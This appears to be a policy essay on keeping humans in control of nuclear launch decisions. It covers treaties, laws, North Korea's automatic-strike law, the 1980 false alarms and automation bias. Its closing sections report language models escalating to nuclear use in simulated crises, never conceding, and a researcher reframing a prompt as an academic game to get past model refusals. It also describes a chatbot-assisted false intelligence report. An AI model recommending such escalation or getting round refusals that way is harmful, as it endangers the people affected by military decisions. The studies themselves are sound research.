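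The two governments may also have needed vague wording to reach an agreement. To define human control precisely, each would have had to reveal something about how its own command system works, and both have good reasons to hide that from an enemy who might plan a decapitation strike. Governments can also agree on a limit more easily before either wants to cross it, but these two have not yet shown that they would respect the limit when it became inconvenient.

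The statement is still a modest obstacle to a public dead hand. Lowther and McGiffin's plan relies on the president warning the adversary that the automatic mode is on, and a president could not easily do so without contradicting what the United States affirmed in Lima. The statement hardly hinders a secret system, which would avoid that public contradiction.

Progress since Lima has been slow. In 2024, Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that it was unclear what would follow. Two years later, the two governments have a channel for incidents but have not publicly defined an incident, and their understanding covers more weapons but is worded more loosely. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, gave one reason in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She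 said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing with each other, which makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together".

Trump and Xi could still take a smaller step when they meet again, which they plan to do at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could state whether they count it as human control when a leader approves a response in advance and a machine then triggers it. Neither country would have to admit inspectors or reveal anything about its bunkers, and if one refused to answer, the other would learn something from the refusal.

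## What have other nuclear states, national laws and the United Nations committed to?

The Lima statement covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. Britain and France have joined the United States in a promise that is wider in some respects, and Congress has written a mild version of the principle into law. Russia has refused to support similar wording at the United Nations, and North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike.

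### American policy and American law

The main statement of American policy is in the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. In it, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use.

This goes further than the Lima sentence. "Executing" covers the officers who send the order and the crews who carry it out, and "informing" covers at least some warning and advice. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would violate the policy even if the president had approved every response in advance, because software would execute the decision. But the review did not specify which actions are critical. If officials decided that filtering satellite data was not critical, they could automate it completely and still claim to be following the policy.

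The review guides only the executive branch. A president can replace it without asking Congress, and a court would be very unlikely to enforce it. In October 2024, Biden's White House gave the principle more force inside the government when its rules on AI for national security agencies prohibited removing the human from these same actions. An official who did so would have been breaking an instruction, not just departing from a policy paper. The rules still rested on the president's authority, so a later president could withdraw them.

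The clearest official evidence that the Trump administration has kept the policy is a joint statement at the United Nations. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for France, Britain and the United States, restates their promise to keep "human control and involvement" in every critical step of advising on a nuclear decision or carrying it out. That wording is slightly vaguer than "in the loop", but the statement is a better source than the unnamed defence official who gave a similar assurance during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026.

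In December 2024, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of these safeguards is the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This nearly closes the gap in the Lima sentence, since a machine that launched a response approved in peacetime would need no human action at the time. A president could argue that switching the machine on was the positive action, but that would be a strained reading of the text.

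The president cannot repeal this section alone, but Congress could repeal it in the defence authorisation act it passes every year. However, the section is a statement of policy that uses the verb "should". It prescribes no penalty and withholds no money, so a president who ignored it would probably face political trouble but little legal trouble. It also applies only to AI, so it might not cover a trigger with a few fixed rules, like the one Soviet engineers designed, although the Lima sentence would.

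In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a stricter bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on an autonomous weapon system that could, without "meaningful human control", launch a nuclear weapon or choose targets for such a launch. The ban would have bound the executive branch, and only another act of Congress could have lifted it. The bill had not passed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so it lapsed.

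The bill would have kept the president's sole authority to order a strike but made it illegal for the president to pay for a machine to do so.

### The British and French promise

In June 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence promised in a strategy for military AI to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The next month, in a joint paper submitted to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States made the commitment that they repeated in 2025.

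Neither promise is legally binding, so a British or French government could change its policy without breaking any treaty, although it would have to explain the change to two allies that had made the same promise. Britain's letters of last resort seem compatible with its promise, because a submarine commander has to open the letter and the crew has to act on it.

The United States then tried to get other governments to make the same commitment. In February 2023 it published a draft political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and invited them to join. The draft contained almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons as the three allies' paper. The final version, published that November with its first group of endorsing states, omitted the sentence.

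The removal did not change American policy, because the sentence in the posture review still stood. It may have made the declaration easier to sign, since nearly all the governments that joined have no nuclear weapons and could not have carried out the promise. But more than fifty states have now endorsed an American text on military AI that contains no promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

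The United States went back to asking the other nuclear powers directly. According to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, State Department official Paul Dean said in May 2024 that China and Russia would be welcome to make the same statement. China did so in part six months later, in Lima. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call that a valuable first step and call overall progress towards agreement among nuclear-armed states "modest".

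### The General Assembly's demand

Mexico took the matter to the United Nations in 2025. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has three main parts:

- The Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI.
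- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They are also to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, how they put this into practice.
- It stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

The demand is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers the whole command system, not just the decision to use the weapons. The preamble also mentions the risk that AI could distort the conditions in which leaders decide and leave them less time to respond. But a General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states, however strongly it is worded. This one provides for no inspections, and Mexico assured delegates that it would create no new mechanism or process.

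The Assembly also did not define human control. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it neglected what is specific to ensuring human control over nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. Egypt also supported the resolution, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition to seek agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it.

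The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, lists six nuclear-armed states as voting against (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and three as abstaining (China, India and Pakistan). Neither the United States nor China supported the resolution, although its preamble quotes their statement from Lima.

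In their joint explanation, the three Western powers objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They had a point, since the preamble mentions opportunities for AI in disarmament and in verifying it, but not, for instance, in making early warning more accurate. Yet this hardly required a vote against the text. Japan and Australia shared the concern about balance, but Japan abstained and Australia voted in favour.

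RSIS suggests that the nuclear states wanted to avoid even a non-binding resolution because it could still create expectations about their conduct. That fits the United States' vote against a broader resolution on military AI. It had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, warning of "a global governance regime" for the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American vote on nuclear command may therefore reflect Washington's dislike of United Nations oversight more than its view of human control.

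### Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel

The day before the committee vote, Russia's delegate called the resolution premature, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He wanted the nuclear states to discuss the subject among themselves first, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. He also argued that governments had no shared definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, so they could interpret any commitment differently.

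This last objection fairly describes the Lima statement too. But it is a reason to negotiate definitions or publish one's own, and Russia offered none. If Khalin is right that Russia's leaders can switch their retaliation system to an automatic mode, it would also have been more awkward for Russia than for the others to affirm that no such system will initiate a nuclear decision by itself.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, last revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president but does not settle when the president must make it. A president who turned on an automatic mode at the start of a crisis could claim to have made the decision then, and nothing in the doctrine clearly contradicts that claim.

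India's policy is closer to a promise of human control than its abstention suggests. Under its 2003 doctrine, only the civilian political leadership can authorise nuclear retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority. In 2026 India also made a statement on the subject at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that this statement agrees with resolution 80/23 that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions. Both the doctrine and the statement are policy that an Indian government could revise.

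Pakistan has warned about the danger in general terms. According to Dawn, its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI-driven command and control systems posed "a grave danger" and that AI applications without meaningful human control should be prohibited. Pakistan also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI without guardrails could speed up decisions until they were beyond human control.

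Both statements are about what all governments should do, and neither is a specific promise about Pakistan's own launch procedures. RSIS reports that Pakistan argued the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and disclose information about them. The second complaint suggests that Pakistan was uneasy about the request to publish its policies.

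Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, which makes it hard for it to promise to keep them under human control. At the meeting where Russia explained its vote, the Israeli delegate gave reasons for three other votes but not for this one. Israel stays silent on nearly every question about its arsenal, so its silence here isn't evidence of an interest in automation.

### North Korea's "automatic" strike

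North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state whose published law explicitly provides for an automatic nuclear strike. Its parliament adopted the law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022, and state media released the text in English. Article 3 gives the head of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. A command body whose members he appoints assists him in making and carrying out decisions about these weapons.

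The same article also covers decapitation. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the nuclear command and control system, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under an operation plan decided in advance. The strike's targets include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command.

"Automatically" could mean any of three things here:

| Reading | What would happen | How well it fits |
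|---|---|---|
| A machine | Sensors detect an attack on the command system and equipment sends the launch order | Possible, but the law describes no such equipment |
| A standing order | Officers launch under the advance plan without waiting for Kim | Fits the wording best |
| A warning to enemies | Nothing beyond the usual procedures, whatever the text implies | Possible, and compatible with either of the others |

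The law most likely describes a standing order, which would be a form of predelegation. It refers to a plan and a group of people, and lawyers often use "automatically" for something that follows without a further decision, as when a contract renews. A machine would also need sensors and communication links that kept working under attack, and North Korea's are probably much poorer than those the Soviet Union had in the 1980s. But simple electronics could apply a few fixed rules, so North Korea's lack of advanced technology does not rule out a machine.

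The condition for launching is more worrying than the word "automatically". Under the law, the command system only has to be in danger, so the North Koreans, unlike Perimeter's officers, need not wait for nuclear explosions. They could launch after a non-nuclear attack, even if Kim were alive and in contact. If a conventional missile hit a command post near Pyongyang during a limited clash, an officer could reasonably conclude that the condition had been met. The requirement to launch "immediately" would then discourage him from waiting to find out more. He would be in much the same position as the American commanders whose instructions, until 1968, called for a full nuclear response even to a conventional attack.

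The broad wording may be deliberate. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership with conventional weapons in a war, and a threat that applied only to nuclear attacks would not have covered such a strike. North Korea also avoided the Soviet mistake of keeping its deterrent secret. Publishing the law gave Seoul and Washington a reason to doubt that killing Kim would prevent retaliation, whether or not North Korea has a special system to carry it out.

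In September 2023 North Korea amended its constitution to include the policy of building up its nuclear forces. The amendment made the policy harder to renounce, at least symbolically, but did not specify how the automatic strike would work. In April 2024 state media reported a drill for a nuclear counterattack that used a command system called Haekbangasoe, or "nuclear trigger". Kim was present and in charge, so the drill is poor evidence of what would happen without him.

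Kim controls the parliament that passed the law, so it hardly binds him, but it may well bind his officers. It could oblige them to launch, whereas in most countries a law on nuclear command would restrain the people who control the weapons.

### The treaty conferences of 2026

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a chance to agree on human control at their conference in New York in April and May 2026. The treaty has 191 parties, including the five states it recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The conference works by consensus, so any wording it adopted would have had the support of all five.

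Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals to keep humans in control of nuclear command had unusually broad support at first. Backers of some version included the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents many developing countries, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. But the language on AI was removed from the draft. According to InDepthNews (2026), only Russia had opposed it in earlier versions.

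If that account is right, Britain, France and the United States were willing to accept some wording on the subject only months after voting against the resolution. This supports the view that they objected more to that text, or to its origin, than to the principle. Russia's position also looks firmer than a complaint about timing, because this forum was smaller than the General Assembly and included all five recognised nuclear powers.

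The conference collapsed on 22 May, the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the collapse to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. Even an agreed outcome would have included nothing on AI in nuclear command, because the relevant wording had already been removed.

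The nuclear-weapon states consulted again in the autumn, but no resulting joint promise on AI is publicly known. In November, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still described human launch authority as "a broad political principle" that governments needed to turn into operational safeguards. Governments could start in the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen that month.

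On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, all states without nuclear weapons, called on nuclear-armed countries to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine nuclear-armed countries had boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, so the appeal has no legal effect on the nuclear-armed countries.

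No existing agreement gives one nuclear state the right to examine another's launch procedures. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. Its inspectors counted missiles and warheads but had no right to examine the software or standing orders behind a launch. The table therefore lists only checks within each country.

| State | Commitment on human control | Legal force | Ways to check it |
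|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for critical actions; positive human action to carry out a decision; Lima statement | Policy the president can change, plus a statute without penalties | Congressional hearings and briefings |
| Britain | Human political control at all times; joint promise with France and the United States | Policy only | Questions in Parliament |
| France | Joint promise with Britain and the United States | Policy only | Questions in parliament |
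| China | Lima statement | Political statement only | None known |
| Russia | President decides on use; no promise about automation | Presidential decree | None known |
| India | Civilian leaders authorise use; human judgement at the core | Policy only | Questions in parliament |
| Pakistan | General calls for human control, with no specific promise about its own weapons | None | None known |
| Israel | None | None | None known |
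| North Korea | Kim decides, but a strike follows "automatically" if command is in danger | Statute that Kim can change at will | None known |

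## How much of the decision is human when machines supply the warning and advice?

A president could personally approve every nuclear launch, as the promises of human control require, and still contribute very little to the decision if software had done all the work leading up to the approval. No nuclear state is publicly known to have gone that far, but American warning systems already use software at several steps, and the Pentagon is exploring AI for some of them.

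### Uses in service and uses on paper

Nearly all the public evidence is American. When General Cotton said in 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to speed up decisions, he was describing an aim rather than existing equipment. In June 2026 War on the Rocks asked Scharre and Depp whether nuclear AI was a priority for the Pentagon, and they said it was "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continued, such as using AI to defend nuclear command networks against cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) reports that researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology went to Strategic Command's deterrence symposium that summer to discuss "emerging findings" on AI in nuclear command, so at least part of the subject is still at the research stage.

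The Pentagon already uses AI in conventional war, including for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that, before that war, the Maven targeting system let one Army corps use 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. That reduction in staff helps explain why commanders want similar tools elsewhere.

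For missile warning, the public record consists mostly of plans. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. There is no public confirmation that either is in use.

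The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) sounds more alarmed. Isabelle Williams writes that AI's potential role in nuclear operations is already "an emerging reality", and lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The article names no nuclear system that uses AI, and most of the work it lists is done around nuclear forces, so it is compatible with what Scharre and Depp said. Williams is right that this surrounding work matters, because an AI-written intelligence report could influence a president's view of a crisis even if no warning centre used AI.

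### From the sensor to the president

The table follows one warning through the American system and separates what software does now from what AI might add.

| Step | What software does now | What AI might add | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite or radar picks something up | Detects and tracks possible launches | Filtering out objects whose speed, shape or altitude does not fit a missile (in development in 2024) | Interpret what remains |
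| The warning centre assesses it | Estimates where the missile will land | Scoring the match between its heat and that of known missiles (suggested by analysts) | Declare whether the attack is real |
| Officers confer | Carries the assessment to other command posts | Summarising satellite, radar and intelligence data in one picture (plans announced in 2026) | Question the assessment, then raise or end the alert |
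| The president decides | Little is publicly known | Ranking the prepared responses by how well they fit the attack (Lowther and McGiffin's proposal) | Choose a response, or none |
| The order goes out | Encrypts and transmits the message | Defending the networks against cyberattack (work under way) | Authenticate the order and launch |

No president could look at every warning event, so somebody or something has to decide first which ones deserve attention. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website, cites figures from a Senate report. In 1979 and 1980, between 1,500 and 2,000 events a year led to a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level of call between the command centres. Officers judged fewer than 100 of these a year to be potential threats to North America.

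Suppose that AI does all four jobs in the table that involve judgement. It discards most signals, gives one of the rest a 95% chance of being an attack, summarises the evidence in a paragraph and puts a large retaliatory strike at the top of a list of options. The president reads the paragraph and approves the first option. A human has made the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima statement requires. But the designers decided months earlier what the software would discard, how it would calculate the probability and how much doubt the summary would mention. The president may not know about those choices.

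Even an accurate score is easy to misread. Suppose, for illustration, that the software examines 100 suspicious events a year and that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. Suppose also that it detects practically every real attack but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless events. Over those 1,000 years, it would raise about 100 false warnings and one true one. The software would be 99.9% accurate, but each warning would have only about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis made an attack 100 times as likely, the same warning would have about a 50% chance of being real.

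So the meaning of a warning depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the sensors detected anything, and estimating that likelihood is a political judgement. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the context to tell whether it is a genuine threat. A president, or an adviser who knows the adversary, can supply that context, but only if they know what the score already includes. Otherwise they might count the crisis twice or not at all.

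### The June 1980 false alarms

In June 1980, American duty officers had contradictory information from two sources. Podvig pieced together what happened from the Senate report, a memorandum from the defence secretary to President Carter, and papers from the Pentagon and NORAD, the warning command. These documents differ on some of the times and details.

NORAD received data from all the warning satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to a command centre in the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska. These three also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. Their officers therefore had two sets of displays, one showing some of the raw sensor data and the other showing NORAD's conclusions from all of it.

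The trouble began on 28 May, when the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles and the display in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers vanished within seconds. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. According to the Senate report, staff telephoned NORAD and learned that it had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless ordered the bomber and tanker crews on alert to board their aircraft and start the engines, within about two minutes of the first reading. NORAD declared all clear at 2:28. The display emptied, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. At 2:31, the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Strategic Air Command had no direct data from the radars supposedly tracking them, so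 it depended on NORAD to tell it whether they existed.

At 2:37 the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine missiles, and two minutes later its duty officer called a Missile Display Conference. Soon afterwards a display, probably the same one, showed 220 land-based missiles that had "already impacted". NORAD judged the information false at 2:40. According to the Senate report, all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong. Yet at 2:49 the duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, which sets off measures to protect the forces. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later. NORAD gave a formal "no" at 2:54, the conference ended at 2:57, and Strategic Air Command called off its own alert a minute later.

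NORAD then returned its computers to the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. On 6 June the error recurred. The display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,000 missiles, the one at the Pentagon showed six, and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. Strategic Air Command again sent crews to start their engines. This time the officers at the Pentagon called a conference within two minutes and ended it about two minutes later, after NORAD had formally said there was no attack. Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

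The cause was a 47-cent computer chip that inserted the digit 2 at random into messages from NORAD to the other centres. NORAD sent these messages constantly so that the centres could check that the circuits worked, and each message had a field for the number of incoming missiles. Engineers had meant this as a clever feature, but it gave the system a new way to fail. The chip does not quite explain everything, because a stray 2 does not account for the display of 9,000 missiles or the one of six.

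NORAD told the Senate investigators that computers or communications equipment sent out false information of this kind two or three times a year. Nobody recorded these errors before June 1980, so although there were records of thousands of conferences about real physical signals, they didn't show how reliable the equipment was.

### An officer who follows the screen

Podvig concludes from these alarms that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see from direct satellite and radar data that no attack was under way, yet they still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. On 3 June, NORAD told the others at least three times that the attack was not real, but the alert continued until the formal answer. The Senate report explains the Threat Assessment Conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat.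 Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, because the officers could have stopped much earlier.

Podvig blames the officers' checklists, and the assumption behind them that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. An officer who has learned to expect an attack will tend to read doubtful evidence as one, even when the procedure leaves room for judgement. He suggests that a checklist option to distrust the machine might have helped, since the officers apparently did not feel able to add one themselves.

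The argument is convincing for Strategic Air Command on 6 June. By then everyone knew that the system was producing false warnings of attack, but the controller still sounded the alarm when the display showed an attack, just as an automatic link would have done.

It is less convincing for the episode as a whole. No bombers took off to attack, nobody called a conference with the president, and NORAD's staff gave the right answer every time because they could look at the sensors themselves. Starting engines was also a sensible response to a doubtful warning, because it could be undone within minutes, while bombers on the ground in a real attack might have been destroyed. Podvig accepts that the step was reversible and arguably not escalatory on its own. A rule that tolerates many false alarms is reasonable for starting engines, though it would be disastrous if applied to launching missiles.

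Podvig then asks the reader to imagine the officers looking at an assessment from a sophisticated AI algorithm instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the algorithm had reached its result. He doubts it matters much whether the technology is AI or older, and thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions built into it are more important.

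If he is right, automation matters most where a warning turns into an assessment, because everyone afterwards works from that assessment. In 1980 the sensors were correct throughout, and the fault was in messages sent after they had been read, so requiring satellites and radars to agree could not have caught it. Comparison with a second display revealed the error. The Defense Innovation Unit plans a system that merges all the data into one picture, which could remove that comparison if it replaced the direct feeds. Keeping those feeds would cost little, but officers would need training to read them and permission to trust them.

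### How often do people follow bad advice?

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues note the worry that officers under time pressure will defer to software, but they also recall that in 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the ship's computer's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

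*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It involved 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst after answering, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was well tested or still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

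People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. They changed their answer after AI advice 29% of the time, compared with 19% for those least familiar with AI and 22% for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think these beginners know enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits. Some of the changes followed correct advice, so the percentages measure reliance rather than error.

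The 2026 study repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers about half as often, 6.5% of the time against 11.6%. The study's summary statistics give higher figures for both groups, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for a poorly tested one, but whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Neither distinction had much effect on the civilians.

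Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials. This figure seems to cover all trials with AI advice, good and bad, so the rate when the AI was wrong was probably higher. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education may help.

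A simpler explanation may be that the cadets resisted bad advice mainly because they were good at recognising aircraft. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, against 52% for the civilians, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who do better in practice change their answers less. If so, the result is less encouraging for nuclear warning, where nobody can practise recognising real attacks. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier.

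Neither experiment comes close to the pressure on a warning officer. Both also gave advice that was wrong much more often than a good warning system would be, so they may understate the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more reliable warning system might therefore leave its users less prepared for its rare mistakes.

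Commanders can also decide in advance how carefully people will check a machine's advice. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected members of Hamas and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the way soldiers used Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required. On this account, people were in control, but commanders made the important decision when they chose an acceptable error rate, before any particular target came up.

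### The Chinese ship

A 2026 case shows how people can pass on an AI's error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026).

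American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Keating quotes CNN's sources as saying "military planes were in the air" when officials discovered the mistake. One source believed the incident had almost started a war between the two nuclear powers.

The evidence for all this is one CNN report, based on four anonymous people familiar with the incident (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Other accounts, including *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), repeat CNN's. Keating points out that it is unclear exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light, but he still calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That goes a little too far, because nobody has reported whether the analyst ignored contrary evidence, asked a careless question or had poor information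 to begin with.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a crisis simulation programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and harder to see where the data came from. This would explain how the mistake got so far, since each officer who read the report saw a colleague's finished conclusion and may have had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had contributed to it.

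Someone caught the error before the boarding, which counts in favour of human checks, but they had far more time than a president facing a missile warning would have. The false report had nothing to do with nuclear command, so a ban on AI in launch decisions would not have applied to it. If the boarding had led to a clash with China, leaders on both sides would have been interpreting missile warnings during a crisis that the false report had helped create.

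### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested what AI might advise by giving nuclear crises to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. An influential early study by Rivera and co-authors (2024) used war games among invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models in that study escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and that some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and co-authors found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options.

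In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side could see the other's choice before making its own.

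At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme step, and a rule that simulated accidents by randomly escalating some moves raised that choice to the maximum. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games but never went to all-out war.

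In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. In games with one, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won 75% of the time. None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing badly. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Two studies from August 2026 used single decisions instead of long games. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 questions, and each model answered each question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model chose a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear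 threats were more common, and the two together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. The prompt said that their leaders expected to win and that a nuclear strike would win immediately, with no retaliation. Five models launched in most runs of every version. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices depended more on the circumstances. When its side was already winning and did not need the strike, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. The language it reasoned in mattered most. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%.

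### What simulated play is worth

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with wildly different results:

| Study | What the model had to do | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a long crisis against another model | Tactical use in 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses of action | Under 2% of answers |
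| Touchent | Choose the last move in a game that a launch always wins | 93% to 100% of runs |

These figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but they vary too widely to support a claim about the model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. The results depend heavily on the rules. In Payne's game, the more aggressive side gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so escalating often helped a side win. Touchent deliberately made launching the best move. He also presented the decision as part of an academic game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that treats the exercise as a board game may launch because that is a sensible way to play.

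The studies are weak evidence about the advice a real president would get. Payne's models acted as leaders rather than advisers, and no staff officer could question their reasoning. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so their results can't show whether people would have been more cautious. When they let models reject all the listed options, the models did so in 19% of the escalation answers tested, often to combine options or attach conditions. The military would presumably configure and test its own system, and newer models have replaced most of those in the studies. No government is publicly known to use a language model to advise on nuclear strikes.

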